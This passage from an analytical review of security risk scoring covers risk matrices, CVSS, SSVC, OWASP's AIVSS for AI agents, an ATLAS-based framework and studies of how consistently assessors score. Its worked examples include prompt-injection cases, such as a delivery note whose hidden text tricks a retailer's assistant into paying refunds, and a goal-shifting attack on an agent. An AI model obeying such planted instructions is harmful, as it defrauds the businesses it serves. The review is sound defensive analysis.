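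Few managers would be comfortable with this grid, because any threat with a probability below one third is green, even if it would bankrupt the company. The refund attack with a likelihood of 12% would be green whatever it cost. A cautious manager would want to recolour the bottom right cell, but that would break the rules. Such breaches seem to be common. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) describes a review of 30 papers from the oil industry, most of which coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

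The designer can avoid part of this difficulty by making each category on both axes cover a tenfold range, such as probabilities of 1% to 10% and losses of £1,000 to £10,000. All the cells on a diagonal running down from left to right then cover the same range of expected loss, so the designer can colour the grid by diagonals. A threat can still have a higher expected loss than one on the next diagonal up, but only by less than a factor of ten. This cannot happen between threats two diagonals apart, so one yellow diagonal between green and red ensures that no green threat has a higher expected loss than a red one. The resolution is poor, however, because expected losses within one cell can differ by a factor of 100.

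### The case for using matrices anyway

Practitioners value matrices for reasons this analysis barely covers. The risk practitioner Talbot (2018) says that matrices keep workshops on track, produce results in time and prompt discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. At the retailer, for example, a developer might call refund fraud "unlikely" and the head of customer service might call it "likely". By comparing their reasons, they could discover, before looking up the rating, that the developer did not know the assistant reads delivery notes.

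That benefit comes from asking how likely and how bad an event would be, and two unmarked axes would probably provide it too. Talbot also credits matrices with presenting complex data concisely, but in a study by Cambridge University's Winton Centre, members of the public got only 7 of 18 comparisons right using a matrix.

In a reply to the critics, Talbot accepts most of their findings but compares them to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which does not show how people use the drug. Talbot argues that the criticism applies to badly designed matrices taken in isolation, and that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two grid. A competent facilitator might well notice that refund fraud needs more attention than a matrix gives it. But larger grids have the same geometry, and if the facilitator has to overrule the matrix to get a sensible order, the ratings contribute little to that order.

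The dispute is also about how assessors should spend their time. Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells risk management software, argues that people who ponder whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would do better to map out possible accidents and check that the critical controls work. Wall rejects the common defence that a matrix is all one can manage when data are scarce, arguing that the experts who choose the categories could instead help build a quantitative model of how the losses arise. Building such a model takes more work than placing a threat on a grid, and the model can produce figures that its readers are unable to check, as the simulation for the Swiss law company shows.

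### Adding and multiplying categories

Many organisations number their categories, for example 2 for *unlikely* and 3 for *likely*, and calculate with the numbers. The numbers show the order of the categories but not how much more probable *likely* is than *unlikely*, so their sums and products have no fixed meaning. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) raises this objection and argues for fully quantitative methods instead.

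Wall gives an example from the US Army, which numbers likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequences from 1 to 4, then weights them by 0.4 and 0.6 without explaining either choice. Wall describes the score as a product, but the scores in the matrix are weighted sums. If the Army did multiply, the weights would scale every score by 0.24 and would not affect the ranking. With weighted sums, a catastrophe that will almost never happen scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8, and a likely event with marginal consequences scores 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4. Multiplying the same codes gives 4 for the catastrophe and 6 for the marginal event, which reverses the order, and labels such as "likely" and "marginal" provide no basis for choosing between the two calculations.

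DREAD, which Mauri and Damiani used for a quick first ranking, has the same weakness. In one common version, the assessor rates each of the five factors from 1 to 3 and adds the ratings. A total of 5 to 7 is low, 8 to 11 medium and 12 to 15 high.

Suppose the law company compares two threats. A hidden instruction that makes one letter concede a large claim scores 3 for damage and 1 in each of the other four categories, for a total of 7. A flood of requests that delays the day's letters scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 9, so it ranks higher. If the company had numbered the three levels 1, 2 and 6 instead, the conceded claim would total 10 and the delay would still total 9. Both sets of numbers put the levels in the same order, but they rank the two threats in opposite orders.

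### The CVSS base score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the best-known severity score for ordinary software. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of security teams, maintains it. Version 3.1 has a published formula for the base score, which describes a vulnerability apart from any particular organisation. When the damage stays within the vulnerable component's own area of authority, the formula is:

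Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The other letters stand for the attack vector (how close the attacker must be), the attack's complexity, the privileges it requires and whether a user must act. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

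For the delivery note that tricks the retailer's assistant into paying a refund, the assessor might decide that the attacker works over a network (0.85), that the attack is not complex (0.77), and that it needs neither privileges (0.85) nor a user's help (0.85). Suppose the assessor rates the loss of integrity low and sees no effect on confidentiality or availability:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 × 0.78 × 1)] = 1.41

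Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Base score = 5.30, which is 5.3, or medium

If the assessor rates the loss of integrity high, the impact becomes 3.60 and the score 7.5, which is in the high band. This rating is the only measure of the consequence for the retailer, because the formula does not include the £50 limit or the 800 refunds. The score also does not include how likely anyone is to attempt the fraud, and FIRST itself says that CVSS measures severity, not risk.

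Constants such as 6.42 came from judgement rather than measurement. FIRST's specialists sorted combinations of ratings by severity, then adjusted the formula until it roughly reproduced their view. Version 4.0, published in 2023, drops the formula. It sorts the combinations into 270 groups, which experts put in order, then looks up a score for the group and makes a small adjustment within it. This makes it clearer where the numbers come from, but readers can no longer check a score with a pocket calculator. Both versions also depend on assessors choosing the same ratings for the same flaw, which experiments have tested.

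### Decision trees instead of scores

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute introduced Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) in 2019. The assessor answers a few questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action without any arithmetic.

The original tree for software suppliers has four questions. Has anyone exploited the flaw, only demonstrated an exploit, or done neither? Is the flaw of little, moderate or great use to attackers? Would it give them partial or total control? Would the harm to public safety be minimal or significant? The answers give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 paths, each ending in one of four actions, from deferring the fix to making it immediately. For the delivery note, the retailer might answer that someone has demonstrated the attack, that it is of great use because fraudsters can repeat it easily, and that it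 gives partial control and does minimal harm to public safety.

A reader who disagrees with the action a decision tree recommends can point to a particular answer or branch, which is harder to do with a score such as 5.3. Organisations can also use different trees, so a hospital and a shop can treat the same flaw differently. However, the categories are still coarse, and two flaws on the same path receive the same action. Someone must also choose the action for each path. Logic can be used to show that a tree is inconsistent, for example if a worse answer leads to a less urgent action, but not that "immediately" was the right choice.

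### AIVSS, a score for AI agents

OWASP has built the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act through tools. It reached version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, according to Ken Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The scoring system is based on the idea that an agent's abilities multiply the harm a technical flaw can do. For example, a database flaw is dangerous in a program that only writes reports, but worse in an agent that can read the database, work out what is valuable and email it to a competitor.

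The assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and rates ten factors as absent (0), partial (0.5) or full (1). The last column below contains OWASP's ratings for an attack that gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant until the assistant gives inaccurate answers.

| Factor | What earns a full rating | Goal-shifting attack |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in critical systems without human approval | 0.5 |
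| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions | 1 |
| Context | Uses many signals from its surroundings to decide | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Behaves variably, with weak safeguards | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Remembers across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works in complex arrangements with other agents | 0 |
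| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 |

The ratings add up to 6.5. The formula then closes part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit and 0.5 if none is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP gives the goal-shifting attack a CVSS score of 2.1, assumes a demonstrated exploit and assumes no effective mitigation:

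Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08, which is 7.1, or high

OWASP concludes that in such a case the agent's abilities cause most of the risk, and recommends restricting its autonomy, tools or memory instead of focusing on the technical flaw. A team can act on that advice and use the list of factors to decide where to begin.

The score is sensitive to the rating of one factor. OWASP gives a full rating for self-modification because the assistant "updates its own goal state". Under its rubric, however, an agent must be able to alter tools or control flow, or write and run code, to get a full rating, and an agent that can update only its own prompts and configuration gets 0.5. An assessor who followed the rubric strictly could defend 0.5, which would make the factor sum 6, the score 6.7 and the band medium.

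Rearranging the formula reveals a more general problem. Let k be the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. Before mitigation, the score is then:

AIVSS = (1 − k) × CVSS + k × 10

This is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. For an agent with a factor sum of 7.5 and a demonstrated exploit, k is about 0.73, so even a trivial flaw can't score below 7.3. A flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 gets 7.8 and one with 9.4 gets 9.8. A difference of more than seven points shrinks to two, which makes it harder for a security team with a long list of flaws to tell them apart. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but AIVSS rates seven of them critical and the other three high.

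Mitigation has the opposite effect. The highest possible score with strong mitigations is 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, so an assessor who judges the mitigations strong rules out a high or critical rating. OWASP's example of an attacker taking over the agent that directs all the others would drop from 10.0 to 6.7, a medium rating. OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional value that its designers agreed on and intend to adjust as organisations report their experience.

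OWASP warns that the scores are not interval data, meaning that the step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. It tells readers not to average scores and to treat findings in the same band as equivalent. This caution is sensible, but the formula itself adds ten ordered ratings and multiplies the total, so the score already relies on the kind of arithmetic that OWASP discourages. Reading only the bands also exaggerates small differences at their boundaries, since 7.0 and 8.9 have the same priority under OWASP's rule while 8.9 and 9.0 do not. The project is now drafting an SSVC-style decision tree to accompany the score.

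### Older scores on attacks against language models

AIVSS is based on the view that the established systems miss something about AI. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested that view on language models. They collected 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction. They scored each attack with DREAD, CVSS, SSVC and the OWASP Risk Rating, an older method that combines ratings of likelihood and impact.

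Mansour Bahar and Wazan used GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI for the first round of scoring because scoring 56 attacks four times by hand would have taken too long. They averaged the three ratings for each factor, rounded the result and checked the reasoning themselves. They measured how much each factor varied across the attacks, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating, and entropy for CVSS and SSVC. Entropy is zero when all attacks fall in one category and highest when they are spread evenly.

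They found that the scores varied little and concluded that many of the factors are unsuited to attacks on language models, especially factors with a narrow, fixed set of values, such as those in CVSS. If nearly every attack arrives over a network, for instance, the attack vector does not help a team decide which to deal with first. More general factors distinguished the attacks better.

Low variation is weak evidence of poor validity, though. The attacks may be alike in some respects, and a good scale would then give them the same value. Averaging and rounding three ratings also pulls extreme values towards the middle. In addition, the coefficient of variation depends on how the categories are numbered. If half the attacks score 1 and half score 3, it is 50%, but numbering the same two categories 0 and 2 makes it 100%.

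Mansour Bahar and Wazan compared the AI-generated scores with published ones for nine known vulnerabilities in ordinary software, and report that the two sets were closely aligned. The CVSS results support this, since seven of the nine sets of ratings were identical, but those scores may have been in the models' training data because public databases contain them. For SSVC, 27 of the 36 answers agreed, but all four answers matched for only one vulnerability, and one different answer in a decision tree can change the action. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments. Such changes could explain why an exploit is no longer active, but hardly why a flaw now gives partial instead of total control.

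### Rules that a computer can check

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) presents a system designed to remove the assessor's discretion in going from evidence to verdict. The system uses scores for an AI project's controls to calculate how feasible each attack technique in MITRE ATLAS would be. It does not estimate how probable an attack is.

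A human assessor looks for each control in designated files and scores it from 0 (missing) to 3 (strongest). For limits on how often someone may query a model, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts to use. If the files contain no evidence of a control, it scores 0.

Next, a manual mapping links these controls to the mitigations listed in ATLAS. Some controls are mandatory for a mitigation, and others are alternatives to one another. The mitigation's strength is the lower of two scores, that of its weakest mandatory control and that of its strongest alternative. Suppose the retailer wants to restrict queries so that competitors cannot copy its model. Access control (2) and query limits (1) are mandatory, while abuse detection (0) and monitoring (2) are alternatives. The mitigation's strength is min(min(2, 1), max(0, 2)) = 1.

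The mapping also marks each mitigation as core or optional for a given technique. The program checks the following conditions from the top and stops at the first that holds:

| Feasibility | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 | A core mitigation has strength 0 |
| 2 | A core mitigation has strength 1, or an optional one has strength 0 |
| 1 | A core mitigation has strength 2, or an optional one has strength 1 |
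| 0 | All core mitigations have strength 3 and all optional ones at least 2 |

If restricting queries is a core mitigation and no other core mitigation is missing, copying the retailer's model has a feasibility of 2. Raising the score for query limits from 1 to 3 would raise the mitigation's score to 2, because access control would then be its weakest part. Feasibility would fall to 1, provided the other mitigations were strong enough. An auditor can trace that verdict through the mitigation and the controls to particular files.

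### What the proofs guarantee

Huang and colleagues prove four properties of these rules. Boundedness means every result stays on the scale from 0 to 3. Totality means every set of control scores produces a result. Ordered consistency means the program returns the highest level whose condition holds. Monotonicity means strengthening a control can never make an attack more feasible.

Huang and colleagues checked these properties with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Testing examples could not prove the properties, because even 15 controls with four levels each allow more than a billion combinations. For each property, they used the solver to search for a counterexample, such as a pair of projects in which the one with stronger controls was rated easier to attack. They ran 302 searches over 32 mitigations and 54 attack techniques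 and found no counterexample, which proves the properties for every permitted input.

The published rules are simple enough to show why. If c is the strength of the weakest core mitigation and o that of the weakest optional one, the whole table reduces to one line:

Feasibility = the largest of 3 − c, 2 − o and 0

This always gives a whole number from 0 to 3, and it cannot rise when c or o rises. The minimums and maximums of control scores cannot fall when a control improves, so improving a control cannot worsen the verdict. The solver is more useful for catching coding errors, particularly since Huang and colleagues rerun it whenever someone changes the mapping. People rarely run a comparable check on a spreadsheet of risk scores.

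All four properties concern how the rules behave, and rules can have all four and still be useless. For example, a program that gave every technique a 3, whatever the evidence, would be bounded, total, consistent and monotonic.

### Tests on five open-source projects

Huang and colleagues applied the rules to specific versions of five public AI projects. KServe, vLLM and TorchServe are programs for running models, Ultralytics is a library for image recognition, and Cassava is an example application that classifies leaves. Public files contain little evidence about matters such as staff training or supplier checks, so the researchers used only 15 of their 62 controls. They left out every attack technique for which those 15 provided no information. The 15 included no controls specific to language models, such as the filter for malicious prompts.

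The assessors calculated an index for each project by multiplying each technique's feasibility by its impact and adding the results. They could not know how anyone would use the software, so they gave every technique an impact of 2. KServe had 19 techniques at feasibility 3, nine at 2, 24 at 1 and two at 0, so its index was 2 × (19 × 3 + 9 × 2 + 24 × 1) = 198.

They then recalculated the results as if each project had the strongest possible version of up to eight controls, including vulnerability scanning, incident response and a list of software components.

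| Project | Index before | Index after | Highest single result, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 6 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 6 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 6 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 6 |
| Cassava | 324 | 266 | 6 |

The index fell for every project, but the worst case stayed at 6 (feasibility 3 × impact 2). Each project still had techniques that lacked a core mitigation. A manager who saw only KServe's 7% improvement could overlook the 19 techniques that were as feasible as before.

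These improvements were hypothetical, so Huang and colleagues also modified copies of KServe and vLLM, adding an automatic list of components and a security scan of the code. In each project, one technique out of 54 moved from feasibility 1 to 0, which lowered the index by 2. The experiment confirms that the program responds to new evidence in the files. It does not establish that either project became harder to attack, because nobody attacked them before and after the changes.

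Cassava's result shows the gap between evidence and risk. It had the maximum index of 324 because it scored 0 on all 15 controls. But a small demonstration program has little reason to publish an incident response plan, and because every impact is fixed at 2, the index cannot reflect how little might be at stake. Huang and colleagues call the index a heuristic summary and prefer to compare the number of techniques at each level, which avoids multiplying and adding ordered categories.

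### What still rests on people

The mapping greatly affects the scores. Huang and colleagues tried a stricter mapping, in which every control linked to a mitigation was mandatory. All five projects scored 324 both before and after the improvements, because a single missing control cancelled the benefit of the others. Under a more permissive mapping, in which any linked control could substitute for the rest, KServe scored 192 before the improvements and 172 after. The mathematics works equally well for all three mappings. Huang and colleagues treat the choice as a matter of governance, and suggest a trial on a few typical projects to check whether a mapping gives nearly everything the top level.

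People also write the scoring guide, and the solver cannot check whether a 3 in it means "strong". One of the 47 controls left out of the tests concerns whether a language model accepts untrusted input. The guide gives it 0 for "closed" and 3 for "fully open", the reverse of what the rules assume. Unless someone reverses that score, accepting untrusted input could make an attack look less feasible, and the proof of monotonicity would still hold. A dagger marks the entry, so Huang and colleagues may intend to treat it differently, but their formulas include no step that does so.

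The control scores depend on the assessor. Huang and colleagues state that the evidence in the files determines each score, and they tested this on a small scale. A second assessor scored the 15 controls for KServe and vLLM from the same files and gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%). For KServe alone, the assessors agreed on 7 of the 15 controls. Across both systems, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.41, or 0.73 in a version that penalises small differences only lightly.

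Huang and colleagues find this reassuring because all but one of the differences were of a single level, but some levels matter more to the rules than others. The difference between 0 and 1 can decide whether a core mitigation counts as absent and the technique goes straight to feasibility 3. In 7 of the 12 disagreements, one assessor considered the control missing and the other gave it some credit. Huang and colleagues do not report what verdicts the second assessor's scores would have produced, so the reliability of the final result is unknown. Their remedy for disputes is to re-examine the files and keep the lower score if the evidence is still ambiguous.

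Impact is the remaining human input. In normal use, the system's owner would score it for each technique, from 0 for negligible harm to 3 for severe harm. Where people disagree, Huang and colleagues advise recording a range and reporting the higher value. They did not try this scoring with any owner. They also did not test usability. They give no figures for how long an assessment takes, and no manager or auditor outside the team tried to interpret the results.

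## Experiments on assessors: do they find the same threats and give the same scores?

The two assessors who scored the same controls for Huang and colleagues agreed in 60% of cases, but two people are too few to show how much assessors generally differ. Most larger experiments have been on ordinary software. The main exception is a workshop on ThreatFinderAI, whose participants assessed a healthcare platform that trains AI models.

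### Scoring the same flaw

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who were using CVSS to assess vulnerabilities. On average, participants had used it for 6.5 years, and half rated themselves advanced or expert. The researchers divided eight flaws in ordinary software into two sets of four and randomly assigned each participant one set. Participants read descriptions of the flaws and scored them with CVSS version 3.1.

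The researchers focused on three of the eight ratings behind a base score: the attack vector, whether a user must act, and scope. Scope is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component's area of authority. They worked out the correct answers from FIRST's published examples.

| Flaw | Rating | Correct answer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDF opened in Google Chrome | Attack vector | Network | About 70% |
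| Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack vector | Local | About 60% |
| Interception of a banking app's traffic | Attack vector | Network | About 60% |
| Malicious script in a link that the victim must click | User action | Required | 76% |
| Malicious script stored on a page that the victim visits | User action | Required | 58% |
| Either of the two script attacks | Scope | Changed | About 40% |
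| Chrome, Acrobat or a database flaw | Scope | Unchanged | About 60% |

About 60% of participants chose "unchanged" for scope whether or not it was correct, so their ratings were almost useless for determining the real scope. One participant likened asking 10 people for their opinion to tossing 10 coins.

Some of these disagreements matter more than others. The correct ratings for the Chrome and Acrobat flaws differ only in the attack vector, and their scores, 8.8 and 7.8, are both high. But if an assessor rates the scope of the Chrome flaw "changed", its score rises to 9.6, which is critical.

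In Wunder and colleagues' survey, participants with more years of CVSS experience did no better, although Allodi and colleagues had found in an earlier experiment that accuracy rose with work experience. Participants who consulted FIRST's documents while scoring did better, and so did those who knew how the documents settle seven tricky cases. For example, only 38% knew that "availability" refers to the performance and operation of the affected component and not to its data. About 30% had never read the documents. All the personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation in performance, so Wunder and colleagues mainly blame the definitions and the documentation.

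The survey probably overstates disagreement on an average flaw, because the researchers chose cases that experienced users had found contentious. But they did not analyse agreement on impact ratings, which depend more on context and drew many more complaints about missing information. Wunder and colleagues also cite a 2015 study of version 2 by Holm and Afridi, who chose most of their flaws at random. In that study, 38% of assessments differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database.

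### The same people, nine months later

Nine months after the survey, 59 of the participants rescored two flaws they had scored before, mixed with two that were new to them. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% gave a different severity rating (a band such as medium or high). This figure seems to count everyone who changed at least one of the two ratings. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) moved to a different band.

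Among the ratings that changed, 27 rose and 24 fell. It seems more likely that people resolved the same ambiguities differently the second time than that they had learned to take such flaws more seriously, which would have made most of the changes increases. Two colleagues may therefore disagree about a score without having a lasting difference of opinion, since either might have scored the same flaw differently at another time.

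Here too, the researchers picked difficult cases. Two of the four repeated flaws were a missing protective setting on a cookie and a server that reveals its version number, and some participants did not think these were vulnerabilities. Some scores that changed band may also have changed only slightly.

### Why people keep using an unreliable score

In the detailed results from Wunder and colleagues, about three quarters of participants agreed that CVSS is useful. An overwhelming majority agreed that scores depend on who calculates them, but only about half agreed that there is too much inconsistency. The summary puts this more strongly, stating that 85% found CVSS inconsistent and 80% still found it useful. Most users seem to know about the inconsistency and accept it.

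The participants have some good reasons to use CVSS. An assessment typically takes five minutes, customers ask for CVSS by name, and a score gives those who find flaws and those who fix them a common way to talk about severity. More than half of the participants said that colleagues often or always check scores before anyone acts on them, so final scores in a company may vary less than those in the survey, where people worked alone. One participant liked CVSS for its questions but disliked the scoring, a view that resembles Talbot's defence of risk matrices.

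Other reasons have little to do with the quality of the scores. Assessors seldom score the same flaw twice without seeing their first answer, and if nobody exploits a flaw, they don't find out whether it deserved a 5 or an 8. People can also use a score to justify a decision they have already made. One participant who wanted a low score for a flaw got it by arbitrarily claiming that the attacker needed physical access.

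The survey excluded people who were not using CVSS, including any who had given up on it, which probably raised the share who found it useful. The participants' approval is therefore weak evidence that the scores are good enough for the decisions that depend on them. About 59% use CVSS to decide which flaws to fix first, so a score in the wrong band can delay an urgent repair.

### How many threats STRIDE teams miss

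In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how well students find threats with STRIDE. Over three years, 57 master's students analysed an ordinary system for publishing newspapers online. In the first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams. After several lectures, they had a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish the work at home.

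Two security experts went through a published catalogue of threats and decided which applied to the system. A team could cover a type of threat by giving one realistic example, without repeating it for every part of the diagram. An exhaustive list would have contained 214 threats on average, and the researchers calculated that one analyst might need 7 to 26 working days to compile it, depending on the size of the diagram.

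The average team spent 25 person-hours on the task, half of them writing up the threats. It found 21 correct threats, missed 39 and reported 5 incorrect ones. On average, teams found only 36% of the threats, although 81% of the threats they reported were correct. Finding a correct threat took about 33 minutes, or more than an hour including the write-up.

Teams varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that worked longer did not find more threats.

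The students rated the first two steps of the method easy and the other two normal, and they did not realise how many threats they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across the ten teams. Scandariato and colleagues suggest that awareness of the difficulty may lead to better results, but thorough teams may also have run into more difficulties because they looked harder. In either case, asking only how easy STRIDE was would have favoured the experience of the teams that found the fewest threats.

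In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system that included login and access controls. Their diagrams averaged about 47 elements, compared with 14 in the earlier years, and the work took 74 hours. Average coverage was 31%, and 76% of the reported threats were correct. These results were similar to those from the earlier years, which suggests that low coverage was not limited to a system without security controls. However, there were only four teams, and only one expert marked their work.

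The 36% coverage figure is a share of the catalogue entries the experts counted, some of which may matter very little, so the students did not necessarily miss 64% of the attacks that would have happened. An incomplete analysis can also be useful. Before the third-year teams used STRIDE, they assumed that the system would check users' identities somehow. Afterwards they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, protected transmission of login details, and sessions that expire. The teams had had more time to think about the system by then, so STRIDE may not explain all of the improvement.

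### Finding the threats that matter

*Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, reports two industrial case studies comparing STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant designed to reduce the number of threats assessors have to deal with. Participants found threats at the same rate with either method, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results.

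An earlier paper, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), reports a case study with partners from the car industry in which the STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. However, 15 of the STRIDE team's entries lacked either an attack scenario or a vulnerability, which left 12 that the researchers could accept as correct. Four of those 12 were high-priority, compared with eight of the eSTRIDE team's 13. The total number of threats documented was therefore a misleading way to compare the methods. But with one team per method, the difference in results could also be due to the people in the teams.

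Changes to a method do not always have a measurable effect. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared analysing each element of a diagram separately with analysing the interactions between elements. According to Mbaka's *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2025), the replication found no significant difference in productivity or in the share of reported threats that were correct. The experimenters did not count missed threats, so one variant could still miss fewer threats than the other.

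### Whether diagrams help

Drawing a data flow diagram is among the more technical parts of an assessment, so it should improve the result enough to justify the effort. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) tested whether having a diagram improves the analysis. They gave 24 master's students two ordinary applications, each made up of many small services. Every student analysed one application using its source code and a written description, and the other using a diagram as well. Half of the students had the diagram in the first week and half in the second, which reduced the effect of practice.

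The students answered six questions, such as whether the connections between certain services were encrypted. They scored 6.75 out of 9 on average with the diagram and 4.79 without it, an improvement of 41%. They took about the same time, 35 and 34 minutes. The gain was largest when the students had to list a service's outgoing connections, which they could read off the diagram but could otherwise find only by understanding the code.

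The diagram did not help the students support their answers with evidence. When asked to point to the relevant lines of code, they scored 2.71 out of 9 with the diagram and 3.08 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The diagrams included links from each item to the code, and students who used the links for more than half of the questions gave much better evidence than those who used them less. However, the students chose whether to use the links, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Providing such links does not seem to be enough for traceability, since assessors also need to follow them.

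The 35 minutes also exclude the time needed to make the diagram. Software can extract this kind of diagram from code, but a company that is still planning its system has no code yet, so someone has to draw the diagram.

In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students in two countries the harder task of deciding which threats in a list were real and which the researchers had invented. The students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. Adding a data flow diagram had no significant effect on their ability to tell real threats from invented ones, although they considered data flow diagrams more useful when they had sequence diagrams too.

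Mbaka also reports that, in the same experiment, performance with and without the data flow diagram was statistically equivalent, meaning that any difference probably lies within a margin the researchers considered negligible. This is a stronger result than a lack of significance, which could mean that the experiment was too small to detect a benefit.

These results are compatible with those of Schneider and colleagues, whose students needed facts that the diagram contained and had to search the code if they didn't have it. Mbaka and colleagues' students already had one diagram and had to judge whether an attack was realistic. A second diagram of the same system may not help much with that.

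Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, proposed a broader test of whether people validate threats better with either a data flow diagram or advice generated by a language model, and better still with both. Mbaka later reported that people did no better with one than with neither, and no better with both than with one. If that holds for professionals, an organisation could leave diagrams out when validating threats and spend the time finding threats instead. Mbaka cautions that students took part in most of this research and that the results may not carry over to real assessments.

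### Catalogues for people without security training

Catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS could make up for a lack of expertise by giving assessors threats to choose from. De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues tested this idea with air traffic management professionals in *The role of catalogues of threats and security controls*. Non-experts in security who used a catalogue identified threats and controls of the same quality as those identified by security experts who used the same risk assessment method without one.

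This is encouraging for an organisation that knows its own work well but has no security department. However, participants who worked without a catalogue found the method easier to use. They were also the security experts, who would probably have found any such method easier, so this comparison cannot show whether the catalogues made the work harder. A catalogue may also be less helpful to people who know neither security nor the system.

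### The ThreatFinderAI workshop

Von der Assen and colleagues tested whether a tool with built-in catalogues could guide non-experts through an assessment of an AI system. The system was a platform, still under development, for collecting and sharing clinical data and training models on them. Four experts first assessed it without the tool. Two specialised in conventional cybersecurity, one in AI security and one in data science. They drew a diagram of the system, gathered information about threats from industry reports and academic papers, and found 44 threats.

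Seven people without cybersecurity knowledge then watched a video tutorial, received information about the platform and assessed it with ThreatFinderAI. Afterwards they filled in the System Usability Scale, and the original experts judged their results.

| Participant's degree | Knowledge of AI | Usability score | Found all relevant threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | Practical | 55 | Yes |
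| Data science | Practical | 70 | Yes |
| Software systems | Theoretical | 85 | Yes |
| Software systems | Theoretical | 52.5 | No |
| Information systems | Little or none | 52.5 | No |
| Pharmacy | Little or none | 75 | Yes |
| Law | Little or none | 45 | No |

The mean usability score was 62, below the average of 68 for products in general, though von der Assen and colleagues consider it acceptable. Four of the seven participants found all the relevant threats, including both people with practical experience of AI but also the pharmacist, who had struggled to identify the platform's assets. All seven felt that they had understood the platform and used the tool successfully, even the three who missed threats. The students using STRIDE had likewise not noticed how much they had overlooked.

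The four successful participants gave ThreatFinderAI an average usability score of 71, and the other three gave it an average of 50. Every successful participant rated it higher than every unsuccessful one, which would have a 1 in 35 chance of happening if usability scores were unrelated to success. In this workshop, people who found the tool easier to use also covered more threats, whereas the STRIDE teams that reported more difficulty found more threats. This may be because the tasks differ. ThreatFinderAI supplies the threats, so people who cannot operate it will miss some. With STRIDE, people have to work out for themselves how general threats apply to the system, and those who stop early may find the method easy.

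The workshop cannot show that making the tool easier to use would improve coverage. Participants rated the tool after using it, and those who felt the work had gone well may have rated it more generously. Some may also have been better with unfamiliar software in general. Seven people are too few to separate these explanations, or to estimate how often other users would succeed. Even if the seven were a random sample of future users, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 18% to 90%.

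The study also had no comparison group using a plain checklist or a printed catalogue, so nobody can tell how much the software contributed. Von der Assen and colleagues do not report how long the participants took or how many threats the three unsuccessful ones missed.

"All relevant threats" can only mean all the threats on the experts' list. ThreatFinderAI's database contained 96 threats, including all 44 that the experts had found. Someone who accepted every threat in the database would therefore have found everything on the experts' list, along with 52 threats that were not on it. The researchers acknowledge that users still have to discard less relevant threats, but they do not report how many such threats each participant kept.

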